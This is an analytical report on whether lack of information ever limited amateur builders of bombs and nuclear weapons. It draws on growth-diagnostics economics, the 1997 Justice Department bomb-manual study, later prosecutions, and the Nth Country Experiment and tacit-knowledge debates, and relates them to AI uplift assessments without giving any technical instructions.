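# Was information ever the binding constraint for amateur weapons builders?

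## What it means for information to be the limit

Amateur weapons builders are people outside armies and state weapons programmes who try to make explosive, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Some act for a terrorist organisation, some for a sect, and some alone. Police, courts and scholars have studied their attempts for decades, partly to learn why some killed people and others failed.

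People worried about the information in printed manuals first, then on websites, and now from AI systems that answer questions in plain language. The companies that build the most capable systems test whether they could help someone make a weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's safety policy of April 2025 with those of rival companies. One test in OpenAI's policy is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI system, compared with the tools that person would otherwise have.

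*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that some experts think future AI systems could let more terrorists make biological weapons, while others regard the whole discussion as speculative. Part of the disagreement is about why earlier builders failed. An AI system that answers questions removes the obstacle if they failed because they did not know what to do, but it may change little if they knew enough and lacked something else.

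### Necessary and binding

Economists use the idea of a binding constraint to decide which problems to tackle first. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which reform a poor country should try first when it has many problems and its government can tackle only a few. They proposed ranking the obstacles by the gain from easing each one a little. In their mathematics, each obstacle has a multiplier, λ, that represents this gain, and a constraint does not bind if its λ is zero. The size of an obstacle is a poor guide to its λ. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax may do almost nothing for growth if firms there see little worth investing in.

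For a weapons builder, the binding constraint is the limit that, if loosened with all else unchanged, would most raise the chance of success. A builder needs instructions of some kind, but they are not the binding constraint if anyone can find adequate ones in an afternoon, because better ones would add little. Harvard's Growth Lab, which applies this idea from economics to real countries, notes that the binding input is usually in short supply and therefore expensive. Training that a plotter will cross a border to get fits that description, but instructions that are free to download do not, at least for people able to follow them.

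Schooling is a harmless example of the same trap. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but incomes did not rise as economists had expected. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare Ghana, where schooling rose a lot but income per head stagnated, with Thailand, where schooling rose less but income boomed. They consider two explanations that are easy to confuse. Perhaps the schools did not produce skills; in six of ten countries in one study they cite, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. Or perhaps people had skills, but something else kept employers from using them. They conclude that nobody can judge whether an input is the binding constraint by looking at that input alone.

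Someone may read a manual and still not produce the weapon, either because he lacks the skill to follow the instructions or because he has the skill but lacks the materials or equipment. He would need something different in each case.

### Knowledge, skill, materials, time

Four limits come up repeatedly. The first is explicit knowledge, which people can write down and pass on as text or diagrams. This is what "information" means in this report's question. The second is skill, or tacit knowledge, which a person gains by practice or from a teacher and can hardly get from a text. The third is materials, the physical things a builder must obtain, including money and a place to work. Some materials are precursors, chemicals that have lawful uses but can also go into a weapon, so the state may control their sale. The fourth is time, the period a builder has before discovery, lack of money or loss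 of resolve ends the attempt.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell," and his first examples were cycling and swimming. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks, but Polanyi held that this knowledge is useless until they practise applying it at the bedside. The same is true of identifying insect species, which takes years of guided work.

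Polanyi also answered the objection that people must be able to put skills into words, since they teach them. He argued that every instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by his own effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. This applies to a teacher in the room as much as to a book.

He did not think the boundary was fixed. Studies of how people move can identify some of the separate acts that make up a skill. This makes part of the tacit knowledge explicit and helps in training, although the learner must still find the knack of combining the acts. That leaves room for disagreement about AI. Unlike a manual, a system that answers questions can respond to what a particular person has just got wrong, which is part of what a teacher does. Experiments are needed to show how much this helps a beginner. Before such systems existed,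 Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, drew a similar distinction between abstract technique and practical know-how among Islamist militants.

Time is the easiest of the four to overlook because it rarely appears as the cause of a failure. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, searched indictments, affidavits and other public records for September 2001 to June 2011 and found 35 plots specific enough to count, including shootings as well as bombings. Seven ended in an attack or an attempt at one, and 28 ended in arrest. He could identify the earliest and latest plausible starting dates for 30 of them. He estimated that plots lasted 270 days on average, and that 95 percent lasted between 33 and 750 days. The police therefore set the deadline in most of these cases. A builder who learns faster or makes fewer false starts gets more done in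 the same nine months, so better information can also ease the time limit.

### Two ways the limits combine

Economists have two simple pictures of production that needs several inputs, and they give different answers about what better information is worth.

In one model of production, which economists call a Leontief structure, the scarcest input alone determines the output. Four wheels and one chassis make one car, and a fifth wheel adds nothing. If information is not a builder's scarcest input, improving it doesn't help him at all. Once he gets enough of the scarcest input, another input becomes the limit.

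The other picture is a row of hurdles, each of which the builder clears with some probability. The chance of finishing is the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) bases a theory of wages and growth on production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the product. Anterola and colleagues apply the same form to the misuse of AI, multiplying together the chances of clearing each hurdle. Each chance is conditional, so p₃ is the chance of clearing the third hurdle among people who have cleared the first two. The multiplication is therefore exact even when people who are good at one task tend to be good at the next.

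A builder's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle. Making one hurdle easier can therefore multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, where p is the original chance of clearing that hurdle. If p is 0.9, the overall chance can rise by at most a ninth, but if p is 0.1, it can rise tenfold.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a builder has a 0.9 chance of getting adequate information, 0.3 of getting the materials, 0.2 of having or acquiring the skill, and 0.5 of finishing in time. The product is 0.027, or 27 successes in a thousand attempts. In the scarcest-input picture, the same numbers represent the share of each required input that the builder has, and the result is the lowest of them, 0.2. The two columns below therefore measure different things, and only the changes within each column matter.

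| What changes | Scarcest input decides | Product of chances |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.027 |
| Information perfect | 0.2 (no gain) | 0.030 (up 11%) |
| Time unlimited | 0.2 (no gain) | 0.054 (2 times) |
| Materials certain | 0.2 (no gain) | 0.090 (3.3 times) |
| Skill perfect | 0.3 (1.5 times) | 0.135 (5 times) |
| Information perfect and skill raised to 0.4 | 0.3 (1.5 times) | 0.060 (2.2 times) |

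Skill is the binding constraint in both columns. Perfect information alone does not raise the chance of success in one column and raises it by 11 percent in the other. A question-answering machine could still matter a great deal if its answers also teach. In the last row, they raise skill from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of success more than doubles. Nearly all of that gain comes from the increase in skill, which nobody would have labelled "information".

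*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) deals with a version of this problem in computer crime. Some early steps of an attack, such as gathering facts about the target, almost never fail, so a modeller gives them a 100 percent chance of success, which AI cannot raise. But the information gathered varies widely in quality, and better information makes later steps more likely to succeed. The paper therefore counts AI's uplift at those later steps.

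Alternative routes complicate the calculation further. If a builder can complete a step in more than one way, the chance of completing it is 1 minus the chance that every way fails. Two independent routes to the materials, each with a 0.3 chance of success, give a combined chance of 0.51. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model with a single low number for such a step understates the danger. Learning of a second route therefore raises a builder's chance of completing a step that seemed to be limited only by physical constraints.

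Improvements also don't always come one step at a time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) study firms whose work is a sequence of dependent steps. They find that the gain from automation depends on whether the steps suited to AI are adjacent, because a firm can then give AI the whole run, including steps that people do better. Counting the steps that AI improves individually would miss this effect.

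Because the chances at each hurdle multiply, perfect information raises the overall chance of success by 11 percent for everyone who starts with a 0.9 chance at the information hurdle, but the absolute gain is far larger for the well-prepared. It adds 3 successes per thousand attempts for the builder in the example and about 73 for someone with a 0.9 chance at every hurdle. An argument that information does little for amateurs therefore doesn't extend to trained people with a laboratory and a budget.

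These figures are for a single attempt, but the expected number of successes also depends on how many people try. Anterola and colleagues compute expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm from each success. Righetti's model of biological attacks by lone individuals separates how many people would be able to succeed, what share of them would try in a given year, and what share would be caught or stopped. In his scenario with more capable AI, the number of able people rises, and so does the share who try, except among specialists. In the invented example, a thousand attempts at 0.027 give 27 successes. If twice as many people try, and the newcomers are as capable as the rest, there are 54, even though no individual has become more capable. If the answers have also improved information and skill as in the last row of the table, there are 120. The assumption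 about newcomers is generous, since people who needed a machine to get them started are probably less able than the rest.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the numbers in such models against experience for biological weapons, because there are almost no successes to count. They still conclude from the models' structure that large gains in information need not raise the overall chance of success much while the physical and tacit-knowledge hurdles stay high. But they think those hurdles are getting lower, and call this reassurance a "monitored, time-limited assumption".

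### Failures with several causes

The models give probabilities, but a historical case has only one outcome. A builder whose instructions were wrong may also have lacked the skill to carry out correct ones, and the police may have been tapping his phone. His failure would then be overdetermined, meaning that it had several sufficient causes and removing one would not have prevented it. An investigator who finds an error in the instructions has found a real cause, but correcting it might not have produced a weapon.

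Such cases are not rare. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, recorded 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. Its report *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) separates plots that "failed", through the plotters' own mistake or change of mind, from plots that someone else "foiled". Sixteen plots involved a failure of this kind. Six failed completely, three partly succeeded, and in the other seven somebody also intervened. START classifies the parts of a plot separately, so these seven do not prove that either cause would have been enough alone. They do show that a historian who credits only the plotters' incompetence, or only the police, will often leave out part of the explanation.

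Another difficulty is that early arrests leave the builder's abilities untested. The authorities or others foiled 82 percent of START's plots wholly or in part. Of the 114 plots with enough detail to tell, 61 came to light while the plotters were only communicating their intentions, and 34 of those 61 got no further than trying to acquire the means. Another 12 reached the last step, mostly because undercover officers had supplied a weapon that could not work and waited for the suspect to use it. Such cases don't show whether the suspect could have built a working weapon, with or without better instructions.

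### The people who leave no record

A more serious difficulty is the selection effect, the distortion that arises when only some attempts, such as those that succeeded or those that the police caught, come to be known. *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2023) describes "plot attrition", the tendency of plots to derail before anyone attacks. It shows with European data that common ways of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether one counts plots or only completed attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not solve the problem.

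Counting plots helps, but only plots that someone notices can be counted. Kaplan's estimates leave out plots that "fizzle out on their own", and START concedes that its public sources may lack cases known only to intelligence agencies. People who wanted a weapon, had no idea how to begin, and gave up never got as far as a plot, and no one indicted them or investigated what stopped them.

Suppose the second thousand people in the earlier example had existed all along but gave up on the first evening because they didn't know enough. A historian with perfect records of the thousand who began would find that nine in ten had adequate information, and would rank information last among the four limits, even though lack of information alone had stopped half of the people who wanted a weapon.

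This bias makes information look less important than it was, and a second bias does the same for skill and materials. Some people find instructions easily, see how much skill or equipment the work demands, and give up, leaving no trace either. Others switch to a simpler weapon. Among START's American plots, bombings were more common in the foiled group and armed assaults in the successful one. A gunman who once considered a bomb will usually appear in the data as a gunman. Nobody knows how large each group is, so nobody can calculate a correction.

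We can still look for a binding constraint by comparing cases. Rodrik (2013) points out in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that if a constraint binds, activities that depend on it to different degrees should have different outcomes. Builders with better instructions but similar skill, materials and time should have done better, and so should builders with better training and the same instructions. Rodrik grants that we can never be certain we have found the right constraint, and that the constraint changes over time. He thinks the exercise is still worth doing because it makes anyone who recommends a remedy say what they believe the limit is and what evidence they have for it.

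The test for each case is whether an inquiry, a court or a published analyst concluded that better information would have changed the outcome for the weapons builder. Such a conclusion is evidence that information was the limit, but a case without such a conclusion is evidence only about people who had already begun.

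## Bomb manuals in the United States: the 1997 Justice Department study

In 1996 Congress ordered an inquiry into much the same question. A truck bomb had destroyed a federal office building in Oklahoma City in April 1995, killing 168 people. Within hours, someone posted instructions for a bomb of that type on the internet. Three weeks later Robert Litt, a senior Justice Department lawyer, told a Senate subcommittee that such guides were easy to find online, in bookshops and even in public libraries.

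In June 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to teach people to make explosives, or to distribute instructions, with the intent or knowledge that someone would use them for a crime. The Senate approved this unanimously. A House-Senate conference committee replaced the proposal with a study, and Senator Joseph Biden's attempt to restore it failed 51 to 48. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 required the Attorney General to study how much instruction was available to the public, how far terrorists had used it and were likely to use it, and what the government could lawfully do about it. According to notes in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, the Act also ordered a separate Treasury study of marking and licensing explosives, which would limit builders by restricting what they can buy.

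The Department of Justice (1997) assigned the study to a committee of its own lawyers and officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), then part of the Treasury. Some members looked for instructions in reference sources and on the internet. Criminal investigators searched their files for bombers who had probably used published instructions, and lawyers reviewed the statutes and precedents. The file search covered only people known to have made bombs, so it could not identify anyone who had given up for lack of knowledge.

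### What anyone could read

A search that the committee called cursory found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress that dealt substantially with making bombs and other weapons. Small presses published some of them for readers who wanted weapons. Others were manuals for soldiers, road builders and farmers, and one example dates from 1918. The FBI's Explosives Unit kept 48 "underground publications" in its library, all easy to buy, and dealers sold similar titles by mail order and at gun shows. A committee member opened a single website and found a list of over 110 texts that any visitor could print.

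Feinstein gave a larger figure in the U.S. Senate debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), citing a terrorism expert's estimate of more than 1,600 manuals in circulation. She also said that when her staff tried to borrow one of the titles found among the Oklahoma City bomber's possessions, the Library of Congress's copy was missing.

The committee had to decide whether printing titles and excerpts in its own report would help bombers. It concluded that the information was already so easy to get that printing it would "create no additional risk". This is close to a judgement that information was not the binding constraint, but it applies only to material that was already available. Clearer or more accurate instructions might still have helped.

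The Department of Justice warned readers not to take the mention of any source as confirmation that it was accurate or valuable, and the compiler of the web list also disclaimed responsibility. The totals of 50, 48 and 110 therefore count texts presented as instructions, some of which may have been useless or dangerous to the reader.

The committee also looked at internet newsgroups. In August 1996 one participant asked for instructions and got an answer the next day, with a warning that the job was probably beyond a home kitchen. Another complained that he had nearly lost his arms following a posted recipe, and someone mocked him in reply. A beginner in 1996 could get plenty of text and even personal answers, but he had no good way to tell sound advice from bad, and the people answering had no duty to help him, so reliable information may have been scarcer than the counts suggest.

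### What the investigators found in their files

Between 1985 and June 1996, ATF investigations of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings turned up bomb-making literature that the suspects had obtained from the internet. The web opened to the public only in 1991, so most of these cases probably fall late in the period. The department did not say how many bombings ATF investigated over those years, so the share these cases represent is unknown.

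Other cases in the files involved printed manuals. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, investigators found manuals in the possession of people connected with the crime. The department believed that these people had brought the manuals from abroad, although the contents came from books printed and sold in the United States. It inferred that the conspirators had consulted the manuals because they had them. In general, the department treated possession as strong circumstantial evidence of use, but it granted that in some cases it had no hard evidence that the owner had used the information.

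In a few cases, suspects had used published information as well as possessing it. A suspect in Kansas admitted building his devices from a popular magazine's account of the hunt for an earlier bomber. The information can hardly have been scarce for him if he found enough of it in a popular magazine.

An FBI survey found that bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994. The FBI did not try to relate the rise to the spread of instructions, and the Justice Department admitted that it had "no empirical data" on what part of the increase, if any, came from them. The web was too new to explain most of a rise that began in 1984, though printed manuals could have contributed. Based on their recent cases, the FBI and ATF nevertheless expected published instructions to keep playing a significant role in terrorism.

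Feinstein was less cautious. She told the Senate that police had found 178 explosive devices in Los Angeles County in the first half of 1996, compared with 86 in all of 1995, and that authorities attributed the increase to the internet. The two totals are not enough to establish that cause, because something else may have changed between those years, including how many people reported suspicious objects.

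### What a manual on the shelf proves

Police would find manuals in bomb builders' homes whether good instructions were scarce or widely available. If they were scarce, the people who managed to build bombs would mostly be those who had found some. If they were everywhere, anyone interested in bombs would own some. Suppose we would expect searches to turn up such literature eight times out of ten in either case. Finding it would then not change the odds that instructions were scarce.

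ATF is far more likely to learn of a bomb that goes off than one that somebody abandons in a garage, so the 30 completed bombings among its 34 cases don't give a reliable success rate. The study also doesn't compare builders with and without manuals, which might have helped distinguish between the two accounts.

The department's examples include people who had instructions but never attacked. Members of a Minnesota tax-protest group learned from a mail-order pamphlet about making a poison, and the FBI arrested them while they were still discussing whom to attack. The FBI also arrested three people in Oklahoma who had several manuals and had started on a bomb. Neither group lacked instructions, but because of the arrests, it is unknown whether either could have carried out its plan.

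The evidence on supply is more useful here than the evidence on use, because instructions were cheap and easy to find, which is rarely true of a binding input. Finding them is unlikely to have been the main obstacle for an adult who was determined to build a bomb and able to judge what he read.

Online instructions may matter more for children. Feinstein cited ATF figures showing that 15 juveniles died and 366 were injured while making explosive devices between 1992 and 1995. She said that most of this came "right off of the Internet", but gave no breakdown. The department described one case in which two Massachusetts boys, aged 11 and 14, found instructions online in 1996 and burned themselves badly on a kitchen stove. An 11-year-old boy is unlikely to order from a mail-order press or consult a military manual, so the web may well have got him started. Easier access may therefore lead more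 people to try, and they suffer some of the harm themselves.

### Nuclear threats

The study also covered weapons of mass destruction, and the nuclear record looks very different from the record on explosives. Publications on the basics of nuclear weapons were openly on sale. The department knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, and about half of them included sketches, information or phrases from public sources, such as technical reference works and thrillers. But it knew of no device built from published information that had produced a nuclear yield, an explosion powered by nuclear reactions.

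The contrast suggests that open publications do not by themselves produce weapons. But the 117 cases were extortion threats, and an extortionist only has to sound as if he has a bomb, so they shouldn't be counted as 117 failed attempts to build one. A passage from a novel may be enough to make a threat sound real. The published information also wasn't equally good in the two fields, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts the communication of nuclear weapon design data. Builders of nuclear and conventional bombs therefore faced different limits on both information and materials, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

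### The law that followed

The committee's lawyers found a gap in federal law. Someone who gave out bomb instructions hoping a reader would use them might have broken no federal law if the two had no agreement and no bombing had yet taken place, because conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and aiding and abetting requires that somebody commit one.

The study also found that Congress could not simply ban the manuals, because the First Amendment protects free speech. The Supreme Court held in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A manual published for unknown readers rarely meets that test. The Court had also refused to allow penalties for publishing true information that was already public, because they would achieve too little. The same reasoning applied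 to a ban on underground manuals, which would leave the information available as long as encyclopedias and government handbooks stayed lawful.

The department therefore recommended a law based on the state of mind of the person passing on the information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the department's report helped the proposal through Congress, but progress was slow. The Senate approved a revised version 94 to 0 in June 1997, but negotiators from the two houses removed it again. It finally passed in 1999 as part of a bill for the relief of one company, Kerr-McGee.

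The result is section 842(p) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. It creates two offences, each with a maximum of 20 years in prison:

- teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about making or using such a weapon, with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence;
- teaching or giving such information to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence.

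Publication by itself remains lawful. An explosives company can train its customers, and a publisher can sell a technical handbook, even though both can foresee that a stranger may misuse the information. The difficult case is a publisher who wants to help criminals he has never met. The department thought Congress could punish him but expected his purpose to be hard to prove. Soon afterwards, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher of a manual for contract killers. However, that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which few publishers will do. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, still pose a version of the problem to students, asking whether a plain set of bomb instructions is protected if it appears on a website that advocates jihad.

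### Prosecutions since 1999

Prosecutors rarely used the law at first. In 2003 a court sentenced Sherman Austin, who ran an activist website, to a year in prison for distributing information about explosives with criminal intent. The legal news service Out-Law reported that he denied writing the guide on his site. A year later, he was still the only person sentenced under the intent provision, according to *Muzzled Activist* (Chowkwanyun, 2004).

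In a later case, reported in the Department of Justice's *Guilty Plea*, an infantry soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas, trained in combat and tactical operations, pleaded guilty in 2020 to distributing instructions over social media. The department's *Marion County Man Pleads Guilty to Distributing Bombmaking Instructions* describes a 20-year-old Texan; the people he instructed online were covert FBI employees. Instructions were a small part of the department's 2024 case against two leaders of the Terrorgram Collective, a transnational terrorist group. Of the 15 offences charged, two concerned bomb-making instructions and seven concerned soliciting hate crimes or the murder of officials.

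The knowledge provision did not reach a federal appeals court until December 2025. Christopher Arthur sold manuals and training for resisting what he called a tyrannical government. The FBI began investigating him after a fatal incident in 2020 involving a customer. In the customer's home, agents found six of Arthur's manuals and fourteen live bombs identical to those in the manuals. The matching bombs are much better evidence of use than possession alone, though they don't show whether the customer could have built them with someone else's manual. An FBI informant then told Arthur that he expected federal agents at his house and wanted to be ready for them, and paid him for training. Arthur received 25 years in prison, 20 of them for the teaching.

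Arthur argued that the law threatened too much lawful speech. Judge Agee (2025), in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, rejected this argument for a two-to-one majority. He stressed that the teacher must know of the pupil's plan at the time of teaching. Someone who sends a bomb-making book to ten people, and learns only afterwards that one of them plans an attack, has not broken this provision. Judge Gregory dissented because guilt depends on what the listener intends, and he feared that lecturers and publishers would keep quiet to be safe.

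Agee argued that such teaching is an integral part of the pupil's crime because without it the pupil "would lack the means to commit their intended crime". As a claim about bomb builders, this is hard to reconcile with the 1997 finding that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions. One possible answer is that Arthur sold more than text. He taught in person for three hours and said that some of his material had no digital copy. But the majority was deciding a point of constitutional law and did not ask what the pupil could have learned elsewhere. The pupil was working for the FBI, so there was no real attack for the lesson to make possible.

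## Nuclear designs from open sources and amateur radioactive collections

The Justice Department's committee knew of no nuclear weapon built from published information, but it could not tell whether the information was inadequate or something else was missing. Thirty years earlier, an American weapons laboratory had tested part of this question by asking newcomers to design a bomb from what they could find in a library.

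### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials in the early 1960s expected nuclear weapons to spread. Analysts wrote about a "fourth country" until France tested a bomb in 1960, and then about an "Nth country", because nobody knew how many would follow. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two that designed American nuclear weapons, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn to produce a "credible nuclear weapons design" from public sources. Both were physicists with new doctorates, and neither had worked on weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has released a redacted record of the project. The pair could use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. A committee of staff followed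 their progress but communicated with them only in writing, because the managers feared that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would give something away. The managers evidently thought that even brief contact with an expert could teach the pair something that public sources did not.

The work took three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a staff job in 1966. Dobson and Selden finished in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of a weapon that existed only on paper. They then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in the style of a television news programme.

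James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the final report, told audiences that the experiment had succeeded. A State Department notice credited the physicists with "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told the two physicists privately that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Their audiences also gave the two men confidence. According to the Nuclear Museum, civilian officials were stunned, but the scientists were not surprised.

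Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that the record supports this verdict. Censors removed the report's conclusions. In the legible fragments of a critique by two Livermore reviewers, the laboratory's calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures, and the reviewers called confidence in the predicted yield "unwarranted". Wellerstein notes that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had corrected their equations using data from thousands of test explosions. He suspects that the paper design would have produced a much smaller explosion than its makers expected, if it exploded at all.

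He complained that nobody except the physicists seemed to believe in the design, but he wrote this before the release of the briefing record in which Frank declares the experiment a success. That record is evidence against the complaint, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Frank may only have meant that the physicists had met the terms of the exercise. The censors removed almost everything Frank said to support his verdict.

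Even a complete success would be weak evidence of what amateurs could do. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not. Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral fellows more strictly, and Frank placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They also had salaries and no reason to fear arrest. By the time it began building anything, a plot that had spent three years on its design would have lasted longer than nearly all the jihadist plots that Kaplan studied.

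In another respect, the physicists made the task harder than a terrorist would. The rules required a weapon that would be militarily significant to a small state, and they chose the harder of two approaches partly because they found it more appealing. Livermore's reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Wellerstein concludes that the experiment is a poor guide to terrorism, since a group that wanted only death and panic could settle for much less.

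### A student at Princeton

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate who described himself as below average, set out to show that an unremarkable student could do what Livermore's fellows had done. He got the idea from a seminar on arms control, where he had read about Ted Taylor, a former weapons designer. Taylor argued that the only real barrier to a crude nuclear weapon, even for terrorists, was getting the nuclear material. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise the paper on condition that he would supply nothing classified. Phillips worked from textbooks, declassified reports, and the answers of specialists at companies he telephoned without revealing his real purpose.

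Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation. No government laboratory published an assessment of it. In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, Lange recalls months of argument on campus over whether the design would work. Dyson thought the sketch was too rough for the question to be meaningful, but he was alarmed by how quickly and easily a twenty-year-old had collected the information.

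That finding covers the supply of explicit knowledge but not the remaining steps, and it agrees with what the Justice Department later found for ordinary explosives. Taylor and Phillips also had a reason to stress how easy design was, because both wanted governments to guard plutonium better. Their case was strongest if getting plutonium was a terrorist's only obstacle.

In February 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the paper, and Phillips went to the FBI. Pakistan eventually built a bomb, and its later history is some of the best evidence on how useful a set of drawings is.

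### From a drawing to a weapon

The main scholarly objection to the paper exercises comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at Edinburgh. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they used the history of the weapons programmes and the recollections of designers to argue that building a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which they describe as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They argued that if the designers died without training successors, the bomb would in a limited sense be uninvented, because a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again, even with the surviving textbooks.

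Much of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* concerns people who underestimated the work of building a bomb. They write that the physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project at first thought turning nuclear material into a bomb would be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its job would be too simple. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

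In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their project top priority, but they still needed four years to build a copy. The Americans had taken slightly less time with nothing to copy. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb.

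These histories resemble the comparison Rodrik recommends, since the copyists had much better information than the inventors and were no faster. But the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the delay reflects limits on both materials and skill.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes two cases that better separate the need for know-how from the need for material. The first is Livermore, which opened in 1952. Its designers had full access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, and the government they worked for already had the material, yet their first two tests failed. In the second case, if press reports are right, China gave Pakistan plans for a bomb in 1982, together with enough nuclear material for two. Dennis judges that this hardly speeded up the Pakistani programme, whose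 staff still had to learn how to build what the plans described.

Neither case is conclusive. Livermore was testing new kinds of weapon, which made failure more likely, and the reports about Pakistan may be wrong. If they are true, though, Pakistan had both the instructions and the material but still lacked the skill.

Dennis expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but he doesn't think the lack would stop it. A government can usually tolerate the delay. For a group in hiding, it gives the police more time to find the group and members more chances to lose heart.

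The amount of skill needed can also fall over time. Dennis gives the example of a laboratory technique for copying DNA, which at first worked only where there was a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. He notes that the same happened with particle accelerators. Early builders often had to hire someone who had trained with the inventor, even though his group had published many papers, while a modern factory can order an accelerator from a supplier. Customers can therefore benefit from some tacit knowledge built into equipment without learning it themselves. Nuclear weapons designers, however, told Mackenzie and Spinardi emphatically that even their huge computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement.

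### The reply

Other analysts think states' difficulties are a poor guide to what terrorists could do. Wier and Bunn (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, reviewed the physics of nuclear materials and weapons and concluded that an attack might be within reach of a sophisticated, well-organised group. They called it one of the hardest missions such a group could attempt, but saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group with enough material would fail to use it.

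Matthew Bunn made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose proceedings appear on openparliament.ca. He said government studies in the United States and several other countries had repeatedly found it plausible that terrorists could make a crude and unsafe weapon, one that no state would want in its arsenal. Besides material, the group would need to sustain a long project and have people who understood physics and explosives and could work metal. These requirements describe an organisation with specialists, and a lone beginner with good instructions would not meet them.

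The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that nothing in their research rules out a crude device, assembled fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts, and they say South Africa did this to some extent. The two sides differ mostly in their standard of success. The historical delays were those of governments that wanted dependable weapons and meant to keep making them, while Bunn has in mind a group that needs a single explosion and cares little about its size. It is unclear how much of the skill that governments struggled to acquire such a group would need, because no terrorist group is known to have got far enough to find out.

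*Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay on two books that warned of the danger, calls the threat of terrorists building a bomb from scratch "greatly exaggerated", but also warns against complacency.

### Why governments concentrate on the material

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. Neither exists in nature, and Bunn told the Canadian committee that making them is beyond any plausible terrorist group. By his account, more than 90 percent of the work and money in the Manhattan Project went into producing the material, and the rest went into designing and building the bomb.

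The Nth Country report suggests a similar scale. One of its appendices estimated that plants to make plutonium would cost about $60 million in 1960s dollars, and that running them would take about $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. Dobson and Selden did not have to find the money or staff, because the exercise assumed that their imaginary country would.

A group that cannot make weapons-usable material has to get it from someone who can. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study requested by Congress, finds that states control almost all nuclear weapons, weapons-usable material and design expertise. Terrorists would therefore need a state's complicity, a lapse in its controls, or its collapse. The last seemed a real possibility in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and the United States began paying to secure weapons and material there. The study describes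 denying access to a weapon, to material or to a nuclear facility as the key to prevention.

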